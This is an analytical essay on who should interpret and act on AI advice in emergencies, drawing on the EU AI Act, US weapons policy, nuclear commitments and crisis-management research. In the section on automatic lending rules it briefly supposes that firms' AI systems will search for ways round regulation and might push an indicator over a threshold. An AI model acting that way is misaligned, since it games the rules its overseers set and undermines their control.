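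The system must also respond to moral reasons. If the town council has decided that nobody may flood the farmland until the campsite is empty, the system should withhold its recommendation while people are there, or at least tell the engineer about them. She can't work out in two minutes how much risk to the campers is acceptable, so someone must have decided that beforehand.

Tracing depends almost entirely on preparation. In two minutes, she has time to remember that the forecast can't detect blockages, but not to learn it. She can satisfy this condition if she has practised with blocked rivers and knows that she will have to answer for the result. Nobody satisfies it if the engineers know about the limitation but expect her to catch it, while she expects the software to cover it.

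She may also have no safe way to refuse. If she keeps the gate shut and the warning is correct, the town floods, and an inquiry may ask why she ignored it. An official who has had no training, sees no independent evidence and expects blame for every refusal has the right to approve but little meaningful control, and her signature mainly serves to identify whom to blame.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check reasonably easy. The engineer should therefore raise the two-minute limit with her managers before the flood season. If she does and they keep the limit, much of the responsibility for a hasty approval passes to them.

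### What an overseer must be able to do

The most detailed legal version of these ideas is in the EU's AI Act. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. The overseer must be able to do five things:

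| What the overseer must be able to do | What it would mean at the floodgate |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know that the forecast can't detect a blockage |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that she may trust the forecast too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | Read the predicted level and its uncertainty properly |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Keep the gate shut |
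| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the gate while it is moving |

Article 14 therefore goes well beyond a right of approval. But the third ability concerns the machine's output rather than the situation, so the engineer could read the forecast perfectly and still not know about the tree. The first ability comes closer to protecting her interpretation, because a clear statement of the system's limits would give her something to check. The article does not require that she have evidence from outside the system or a way to act on a different account of the night. The requirement for a safe halt is also difficult to meet in a flood, because people are in danger whether the gate is open or shut.

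For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article does not require them to use different evidence, and lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration and border control.

The duty on automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act places responsibility mainly on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen but doesn't decide how many alarms one person handles on a night shift. Awareness may not help much either, since many people trust machines even when warned not to, as The Straits Times column points out.

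Deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, have their own duties under the Act. Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer with no authority to refuse would not meet that standard. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision can also ask the deployer to explain AI's role in it.

Providers must keep technical documentation, including a description of the oversight measures, and build systems that log their operation. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own compliance, and it could cite a clear display, a manual and a stop button as evidence. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no minimum time for a decision. A regulator who objected to a two-minute limit on decisions would therefore have to argue that nobody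 could oversee the system "effectively" in that time.

### Which emergency systems the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and it also covers the triage of emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance gives examples of what this includes:

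| What the system does | The Commission's classification |
|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge its severity | High-risk |
| Ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically | High-risk |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Interprets flood or fire data to help a commander position crews in advance | Covered, but exempt |
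| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | Covered, but exempt |
| Transcribes calls and identifies keywords | Not covered |
| Identifies flood-prone areas or models wildfire spread, with no link to dispatch | Not covered |

The Commission can treat a system as high-risk even if it does not act alone. The high-risk list includes software that only helps a call-taker, which makes sense because advice can influence a decision even when a person makes it.

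However, the systems in the lower half of the table are the most likely to shape how decision-makers understand the situation. A commander who sees a map of casualties may assume that it shows all of them, and a flood forecast led the duty engineer to mistake a blockage for a flood. The Commission treats such tools as factual or preparatory. The system that interprets weather data is exempt because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its results. Its provider therefore has no duty to make that review workable, even though the exemption depends on it.

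There is a reasonable case for drawing the line here, because small developers might stop offering useful weather models if every one were high-risk, and a forecast with no link to dispatch can inform decisions without determining them. Other entries in Annex III, such as the one on critical infrastructure, may also cover some of these tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still requires exempt providers to document why they consider their systems exempt, and it lets national authorities ask to see that assessment. Authorities could use this power to ask how the commander is supposed to notice what the map leaves out.

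These boundaries could still change. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which have a section on point 5(d), had not been finalised by May.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026 and that it entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include call dispatch and patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A triage tool that makes clinical assessments may count as a medical device and come under the later date.

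Fire services and dispatch centres may have even longer. The original Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems already on the market comply, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still lists a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. A dispatch system a city buys in 2026 could therefore run for years before Article 14 applies to it, unless the provider changes its design significantly.

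The EU's stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. This is fair, because providers can't easily prove that oversight is effective before anyone has agreed how to measure it. But the same regulation weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support the development of that understanding, which is easier to satisfy with a short course.

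### Human judgement over the use of force

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

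The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American officials have said that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a commander can exercise it without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive therefore doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Most of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

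To get that approval, developers must show realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. This evidence covers the weapon, but no one has to show that the intelligence behind a particular target is sound. A missile that strikes only targets a person has selected counts as semi-autonomous and normally needs no such review, even if software recommended the target. The strike on the school at Minab appears to belong in this category. The law of war comes closer to protecting human interpretation of AI advice, because it requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military.

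The 2023 version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it by date in its agreement with the Pentagon. But it is an internal policy, which the department can rewrite without an act of Congress.

This weakness was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and said a supplier should not set limits on military operations. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, though he did not object to them in principle. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

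If the contract allowed "any lawful purpose", the limit on autonomous weapons would largely depend on a directive that permits them after review and that the Pentagon can change. Anthropic wanted the contract to include a limit that the Pentagon could not change alone. The Pentagon also had a serious argument, because elected governments, unlike software companies, are accountable for their wars. If every supplier set its own rules, commanders might discover during an operation that a tool would not work.

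Neither side's position would have done much to help people interpret AI advice. The Straits Times column observes that the public debate, and part of this dispute, focused on a seemingly binary distinction between fully autonomous weapons and those under human control. Claude was already part of the system that helped planners find and rank targets, and Anthropic's two exclusions did not restrict that use as long as people made the final decision. Commanders could have approved targets from an outdated database without breaching a contract that prohibited autonomous weapons.

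### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly made such a statement. The commitment is political, with no inspections, reports or agreed definition of control. It also covers only the decision, so a launch that a president ordered after a false AI warning of incoming missiles could still be fully under human control.

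An earlier American commitment was broader. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises that year. The word "informing" extends human involvement to the warnings and assessments that reach the president. But a posture review does not bind later administrations, and the human in the loop could still be someone who passes on a machine's assessment without reading it.

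In December 2024, Congress made it US policy by statute that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That principle concerns how a decision is carried out. It does not require evidence that people have checked the warnings on which the decision would rest.

A 1983 incident shows why the earlier stage matters. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellite data indicated that five American missiles had been launched. He judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. He had no authority to launch anything, but he interpreted the alarm before it reached the people who did. A rule that protected only the launch decision would not have protected his role.

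### Can an oversight duty do harm?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, a claim that the evidence on reviewers' errors largely supports. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can say that a person makes the final decision, and the public may accept this. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. On Green's account, a rule meant to prevent a responsibility gap can therefore create a moral crumple zone.

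He proposes that an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then submit its case to democratic review. That would move some authority from individual reviewers to institutions.

The best reply is that a duty of oversight doesn't have to excuse anything. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. On that reading, an unreliable triage system is unlawful however attentive its overseer is. The duty also gives regulators and injured people grounds for complaint they would otherwise lack. Without it, an agency could run the same system without oversight, and the people the system misjudged would probably be no better off.

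This reply holds only if someone enforces the other requirements and checks that the oversight is effective. Green's criticism applies more strongly to the exempt systems, where the human check helps justify the exemption but nobody has to test it. It also applies to an official with two minutes to decide, if her employer can satisfy the law by showing that she had an override button. A regulator could instead ask the employer to run exercises with planted faults under the real time limit, and to report how many faults the officials caught and how many sound recommendations they rejected.

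## Where should authority sit?

If a regulator ran exercises with planted faults, it might find that officials caught too few of them. Their employer could then train them better or give the decision to someone or something else. People who have considered the second option disagree about who should have the final say: an accountable leader, whoever knows most about the situation, a rule written in advance, the AI itself, or the people who design and test it.

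### An accountable leader

Balanutsa, the Ukrainian ambassador, would hold the person pressing the button responsible, and told the panel reported in Khaleej Times that AI can advise but "cannot be the one making decisions". Al Dhaheri, of the Emirates' national operations centre, takes a similar view of grave decisions but would let AI handle routine power and communications failures.

If an organisation names a leader before a crisis starts, the public knows whom to question, and the leader has a reason to prepare because she expects to be questioned. A senior person can also weigh concerns that no single specialist sees together, such as keeping a road open for ambulances and honouring a promise to a neighbouring region.

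Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis make a similar case for business in *Dancing with the algorithm*, for which they interviewed 122 senior professionals in Italian organisations that use AI in management decisions. They argue that some managerial responsibility cannot be delegated, because AI can automate how a firm carries out a decision but cannot ensure that anyone answers for the reasons behind it. They also warn that managers may let AI supply those reasons to protect their own reputations.

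However, senior people are usually far from the scene. Al Dhaheri wants command systems to filter risks and show clear dashboards, which is sensible when a team has 90 seconds. But Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis point out that dashboards draw attention to some signals and obscure others while managers are still working out what the problem is. The leader could end up like the duty manager at the electricity company, with full decision authority but very little sensemaking authority.

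Ben Kite, a former director of British defence intelligence, raised another doubt at the panel. He said that crisis decisions fail mostly because people interpret information badly, rarely because they lack it, and that pressure makes their biases stronger.

A defender of this position can answer that the leader need not interpret events alone. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis recommend "epistemic friction", meaning routines that make people challenge and correct AI outputs. A leader could also keep an open line to someone at the scene who has not seen the dashboard. But if that person regularly changes the leader's mind, much of the sensemaking authority has already moved to the person at the scene.

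### Whoever knows most

On the evening of 4 May 2000, a crew at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico lit a fire, planning to burn 300 acres of dangerous undergrowth before it could feed a larger fire. By midnight some of the crew were exhausted, and Mike Powell, who was in charge, sent most of them down the mountain. Six people stayed with the fire, which was more active than anyone had expected.

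At 3 a.m. Powell asked the regional dispatch centre for 20 fresh firefighters by seven. The dispatcher said he would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at seven. When the centre next answered its phone, at 7.30, the staff asked whether the fire had escaped. It had not, and the crew wanted help to prevent an escape, but the dispatchers understood the policy to allow reinforcements only for an escaped fire. The new crew arrived at 11 a.m., and the fire escaped two hours later. On the Sunday, winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it towards the town of Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

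Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, use the Cerro Grande fire to explain "deference to expertise". It is one of five principles they draw from high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with fewer accidents than one would expect. In these organisations, a decision passes to the person who knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Long service doesn't guarantee expertise, because people can repeat the same experience for years and learn little from it. By this standard, the dispatcher deferred to his supervisor when he should have deferred to Powell, who was standing beside the fire.

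The principle applies more at some times than at others. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of an influential paper on these organisations, describes three ways of working. In routine periods, staff follow rank. When the pace rises, a junior specialist may direct a superior. In an emergency, everyone follows a script they prepared beforehand. Even the organisations that inspired this position therefore rely partly on rules written in advance.

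It can also be hard to tell who knows most. Powell had rated the burn's difficulty on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 because someone had posted the wrong scale online. On the correct scale of 1, 3 and 5, the same judgements would have put it at moderate to high complexity, and Powell was not qualified to lead a highly complex burn. He had the best view of the fire but may not have been the right person to run the operation.

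An expert's reputation can also cause trouble. Paul Gleason, who was famous among firefighters, took over from Powell on the Friday morning. Weick and Sutcliffe raise the remote possibility that others watched the fire less carefully because they assumed he would notice anything wrong. A team advised by an AI with an excellent record might also watch less carefully.

The good record of these organisations doesn't prove that deference to expertise caused it. To test that, researchers would need to know how often less reliable organisations also defer to expertise. And even if the farmer at the bridge knows the river best, that doesn't entitle him to decide how much danger the campers should face.

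### Handing over command

A defender of deference to expertise can reply that emergency services already have an orderly way to transfer authority. Under the Incident Command System used by American emergency services, the agency with primary legal authority over an incident chooses who takes command at the scene. At a fire, that person may be the first officer to arrive. Fire Engineering's *Who's in Command Here?* explains that this officer should describe the conditions, the planned actions and any help the crew is likely to need, then pass command to the first command-level officer to arrive.

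*Establishment and Transfer of Command*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists four reasons to transfer command: a more qualified person takes over, a change in the incident legally requires a new commander, a shift ends, or the response ends and responsibility returns to the home agency. The outgoing commander has to brief the new one on everything essential, and FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* adds that all personnel at the incident should learn of the change.

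Several agencies can also share command. In a FEMA training scenario about a flood, the mayor asks the commander to prepare to transfer command jointly to emergency management, the health department and public works, because the work is changing from response to recovery. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) confirms that the department, whose park service lit the fire at Bandelier, must still use the national system that includes these procedures.

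This arrangement makes it clear who is in charge at any moment, which pure deference to expertise does not. But it moves authority only between qualified officials, so the farmer could never take command. The briefing also passes on an interpretation along with the facts, so a new commander who hears "the river is flooding" will start from that view, just as the engineer did. If software helped to form the account, the outgoing commander could say which parts came from the software and which reports do not fit the account.

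Kathleen Sutcliffe, who co-wrote *Managing the Unexpected*, told the patient-safety site PSNet that organisations need a combination of top-down and bottom-up authority. On that view, one person can command while many others have a recognised right to challenge the commander's account. But both the briefing and the challenge take time.

### A rule written in advance

Officials may not have time to interpret AI advice in a financial crisis. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that AI could compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours.

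When a shock hits the markets, each bank has to choose whether to stay or run. A bank that stays keeps its risky assets, or buys more from banks that are selling in panic. A bank that runs sells its assets and withdraws its money from others. The first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so every bank has a reason to run if it thinks the others will. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to calm small shocks, because many systems will quickly conclude that it is safe to stay. But if the systems conclude the opposite, each will try to sell first. The systems are also likely to react alike, because they learn from similar data and from one another's actions, and most institutions will have to buy them from a handful of suppliers.

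Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks commit to lending automatically when market indicators cross thresholds. Officials would choose the thresholds and conditions beforehand, and nobody would have to approve the loans when they are needed. Danielsson and Uthemann think requiring human approval might even make a crisis more likely, because a bank's AI has more reason to withdraw funds if it predicts that the central bank will be slow to lend.

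Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose staying earns a bank £1 million if no crisis follows and loses it £20 million if one does, while running costs £2 million either way. If *p* is the chance of a crisis, the expected return from staying is 1 − 21*p* million pounds, which is better than running when *p* is below about 14%. Now suppose the promise of automatic loans reduces the loss in a crisis to £6 million. The expected return from staying is then 1 − 7*p* million pounds, which is better than running when *p* is below about 43%. A bank that thinks a crisis is 30% likely would therefore stay if the promise were in place, but run otherwise. Each bank that stays also makes the crisis less likely, so the promise might work even if the central bank never lends.

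The prediction about speed is theoretical. In Danielsson (2024)'s game-theoretic model, AI makes crises faster and more severe. Systemic Risk Centre (2025) also warns that AI is overwhelming human supervisors, but Danielsson directs the centre, so this isn't independent confirmation. But bank runs have become very fast even without AI making the decisions. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day.

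Automatic rescue creates moral hazard, meaning that banks may take more risks if they know help will come. Danielsson and Uthemann would limit this by setting collateral requirements in advance and applying a "haircut", which means lending less than the collateral is worth. With a 20% haircut, a bank that pledges £100 million of bonds can borrow only £80 million, so the central bank is safe unless the bonds lose more than a fifth of their value.

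It is harder to be sure that the thresholds suit the next crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that crises tend to emerge where supervisors are not looking and firms' AI will search for ways round any regulation. A system with access to the threshold might even help push an indicator over it.

Officials could keep the right to suspend the rule, which would help with a slow or obvious failure. Shutting down the AI systems may not be a safe alternative. In the presentation *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) argues that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents, because other systems depend on the AI.

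### The AI itself

Under an automatic lending rule, people still choose the response, but they do so in advance. A further step is to let the AI choose. The argument for doing this where a machine is measurably better predates modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. If the same is true of an AI that sends out ambulances, requiring people to decide will lead to deaths that the AI would have prevented. The override calculation also supports letting the AI decide when it makes few mistakes.

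Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The tree under the bridge is the same kind of fact. But in a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many.

In a second proposal, Danielsson and Uthemann apply the idea to emergencies. A central bank would build an AI to monitor the financial system for weaknesses. In a crisis, the AI would query the banks' systems to simulate how the banks would react to different interventions, then carry out the best one, either automatically or with an official supervising.

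This proposal conflicts with their own account of what AI can do. They argue that AI is least reliable for the most important decisions, because every crisis is different and the necessary data do not exist until it is too late. They also think AI has no intrinsic advantage over human supervisors in preventing crises. They expect organisations to keep giving AI harder tasks as it succeeds at easier ones, until they give it one it cannot do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) had already warned that AI would probably spread through the work of financial authorities "by stealth", even if the authorities preferred to be cautious.

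The proposal is easier to defend as a way to save time. Suppose an AI would choose wrongly 20% of the time and an official only 10%, but the official needs half an hour, and that delay does 5 units of harm. If a wrong choice does 10 units of harm, letting the AI act does 2 units of harm on average, and waiting for the official does 6. If a wrong choice does 100 units, the averages are 20 and 15, so it is better to wait. The two options do equal harm on average when a wrong choice does 50 units.

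It can therefore be right to let an AI act even if it is worse than a person, provided that its mistakes are small enough. This might justify letting the AI make a short-term loan against good collateral, which officials could review an hour later. It would be much harder to justify letting the AI decide which bank should fail.

### The people who design and test it

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, describe how human authority moves as military systems become more autonomous:

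| Level of autonomy | What the system does | What authority people have | What they need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and makes recommendations | They decide directly | Interpret and check the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | They decide, relying on AI | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | They oversee it and can intervene | Set points for intervention and enforce reviews |
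| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within set missions | They design and authorise it | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself | They oversee strategy, away from the action | Test it before use and limit it through doctrine and institutions |

At the higher levels, people exercise most of their judgement before the system acts. Designers and commanders decide what the system may do, how well it must perform in tests and who may switch it on. The system still selects its actions within those limits, whereas a rule such as "lend when the indicator reaches 40" sets the action in advance.

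Unlike an operator with two minutes to decide, a system's designers can run a test a thousand times, ask lawyers and local residents what is missing, and abandon a bad idea before it does any damage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise argue that a person can control a system through work she did months earlier.

But designers can't foresee every situation, and with so many designers involved, it's hard to say who is responsible. Annett and Giordano list diffusion of responsibility as a risk at level 4 and the loss of clear command at level 5. They also note that framing begins to affect people's perception at level 2, where people still make every decision.

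Annett and Giordano want to keep some human involvement at the moment of action. They propose compulsory human checkpoints when a conflict is about to escalate, along with transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit. Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. A missile attack is both risky and urgent, so this advice calls for more human involvement and more autonomy at once, in the case where commanders most need guidance. The essay clearly describes where authority goes as autonomy rises, and its remedy is plausible, but it offers no experiment to show that such checkpoints work.

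### Does AI already share in the interpretation?

All five positions assume that an organisation can choose who interprets a crisis. In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) doubts that the choice is so simple, arguing that software which filters and ranks information already takes part in the social process by which people work out what is happening. A first impression from an AI can become fixed as a group bases later decisions on it. She therefore describes AI as an actor in collective sensemaking, not a neutral tool.

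Comes reviewed 101 papers on "human-centred" AI, a field that aims to keep people in control. Sixty-six covered an AI supporting one person, and only 22 covered an AI dealing with several. No paper combined the ideas of agency, control and autonomy. Comes classified the papers herself, and another reader might have classified some differently, but a few changes would not close so large a gap. The review shows that researchers have neglected groups, though it does not measure how AI affects them.

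Hao, Demir and Eyers (2025), in *Beyond human-in-the-loop*, interviewed 28 managers, data scientists and engineers at nine firms known for using AI in operations and supply chains. They concluded that people and AI produce decisions together and shape each other's contribution, so "human-in-the-loop" is too static a description. People still provided ethical oversight and knowledge of context, especially when a situation was uncertain. These findings may not carry over to a team with 90 seconds to decide.

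If this view is right, it complicates every answer. An accountable leader reads summaries that an AI has written. A local expert may check her suspicion with a chatbot, and the officials who set a lending threshold may base it on an AI's forecasts. An AI with the final say depends on categories that people gave it, and designers learn what to worry about partly from the systems they already use.

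Authority need not be shared between humans and machines just because both influence how advice is interpreted. Influencing an interpretation is different from having a recognised right to settle it, and people can give that right to one person even when many others, and several machines, have influenced her. For example, a minister's advisers may shape everything she believes about a flood, yet parliament can still hold her alone responsible for the response.

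The challenge is a stronger objection to the idea that granting people the right to interpret AI advice is enough. If a commander cannot tell which parts of her understanding of the crisis came from an AI, she will struggle to ask what the AI left out. Comes suggests designing systems that can fall back to lower levels of automation. Such a system would slow down, show where its information came from, invite disagreement and, if necessary, hand decision authority back to people. This remedy depends on authority being able to return to people, who would need enough knowledge of their own to use it.

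### Different decisions in the same emergency

The five positions suit different decisions, depending mainly on how much time there is, whether people can undo the action, whether anyone can check the answer, and how much people disagree about values.

| Decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | Can anyone check the answer? | Are the values contested? | Who or what should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
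| Which power line to repair first | Minutes | Mostly | Yes, crews report back | A little | AI, with crews able to correct it |
| Why a river gauge reads high | An hour | Yes | Yes, at the bridge | No | Whoever knows the river |
| Whether to lend to banks in a run | Minutes or hours | Partly | Only in part | Somewhat | A rule written in advance |
| Whether to board a foreign ship | Hours | No | Yes, from the cargo records | Strongly | An accountable leader |
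| Whether to move hospital patients before a flood | Hours | No | The forecast, but not the moral weights | Strongly | An accountable leader |
| Whether to intercept a missile above a town | 90 seconds | No | Only in part | Strongly | An operator, within limits people have set and tested |

When time is short, people have to settle more of the decision beforehand, through rules or system design. They can let a less reliable decision-maker take actions that are easy to undo. When answers can be checked, both the expert and the AI can build a record of right and wrong answers, and only such a record can show which of them deserves trust. When people disagree about values, a good record is not enough, and those affected also need someone who is accountable for the choice.

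A single emergency can contain several of these decisions. On the night of the flood warning, the engineer and the farmer are best placed to work out why the gauge is high. The town council should have decided beforehand how much danger it may impose on the campers. The engineer then decides whether to open the gate, and software could close it again if the water reached a level the council had set. An organisation that gives all these decisions to one person or machine will assign some of them wrongly.

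The missile is the hardest case because the operator has to rely on limits set in advance, and these will sometimes fit the situation badly. When they do, there will be no time to find out whether a person at the controls would notice the problem or make matters worse.

### Facts and values in the disagreement

Although their slogans differ, the advocates agree on two points. First, they want organisations to prepare before a crisis. Balanutsa said that Ukraine had learned "the hard way" that nobody has time to test systems once a crisis has begun, and Danielsson and Uthemann want lending arrangements in place beforehand for the same reason. Second, they would all let people set the aims. Even the central bank's AI would serve a mandate that governments had set.

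Some of their disagreements are about facts. Central banks could test banks' AI systems together in a simulation to see how fast a run would be. They could also check whether a proposed threshold would have triggered lending in past crises, and how often it would have done so outside them. Emergency services could use exercises to find out whether teams recognise the right expert in time, and how often a senior official improves on the AI's choice. Good results might persuade a supporter of one position to adopt another.

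No amount of testing would settle other disagreements. Two people could agree that an AI would save three more lives a year than an accountable commander and still disagree about whether that is enough to justify giving up human control of the decision. They could also agree on how much automatic lending would calm the markets but disagree about whether taxpayers should bear the risk.

Some claims that sound factual also depend on values. Suppose an AI dispatches ambulances, and the average wait falls from 9 minutes to 7 in town but rises from 15 to 20 in the surrounding villages. If 90% of calls come from the town, the overall average falls from 9.6 minutes to 8.3, so the AI does better by that standard even though villagers wait longer on average. Someone has to choose the standard before anyone can say that the AI performs well enough to be given the decision.
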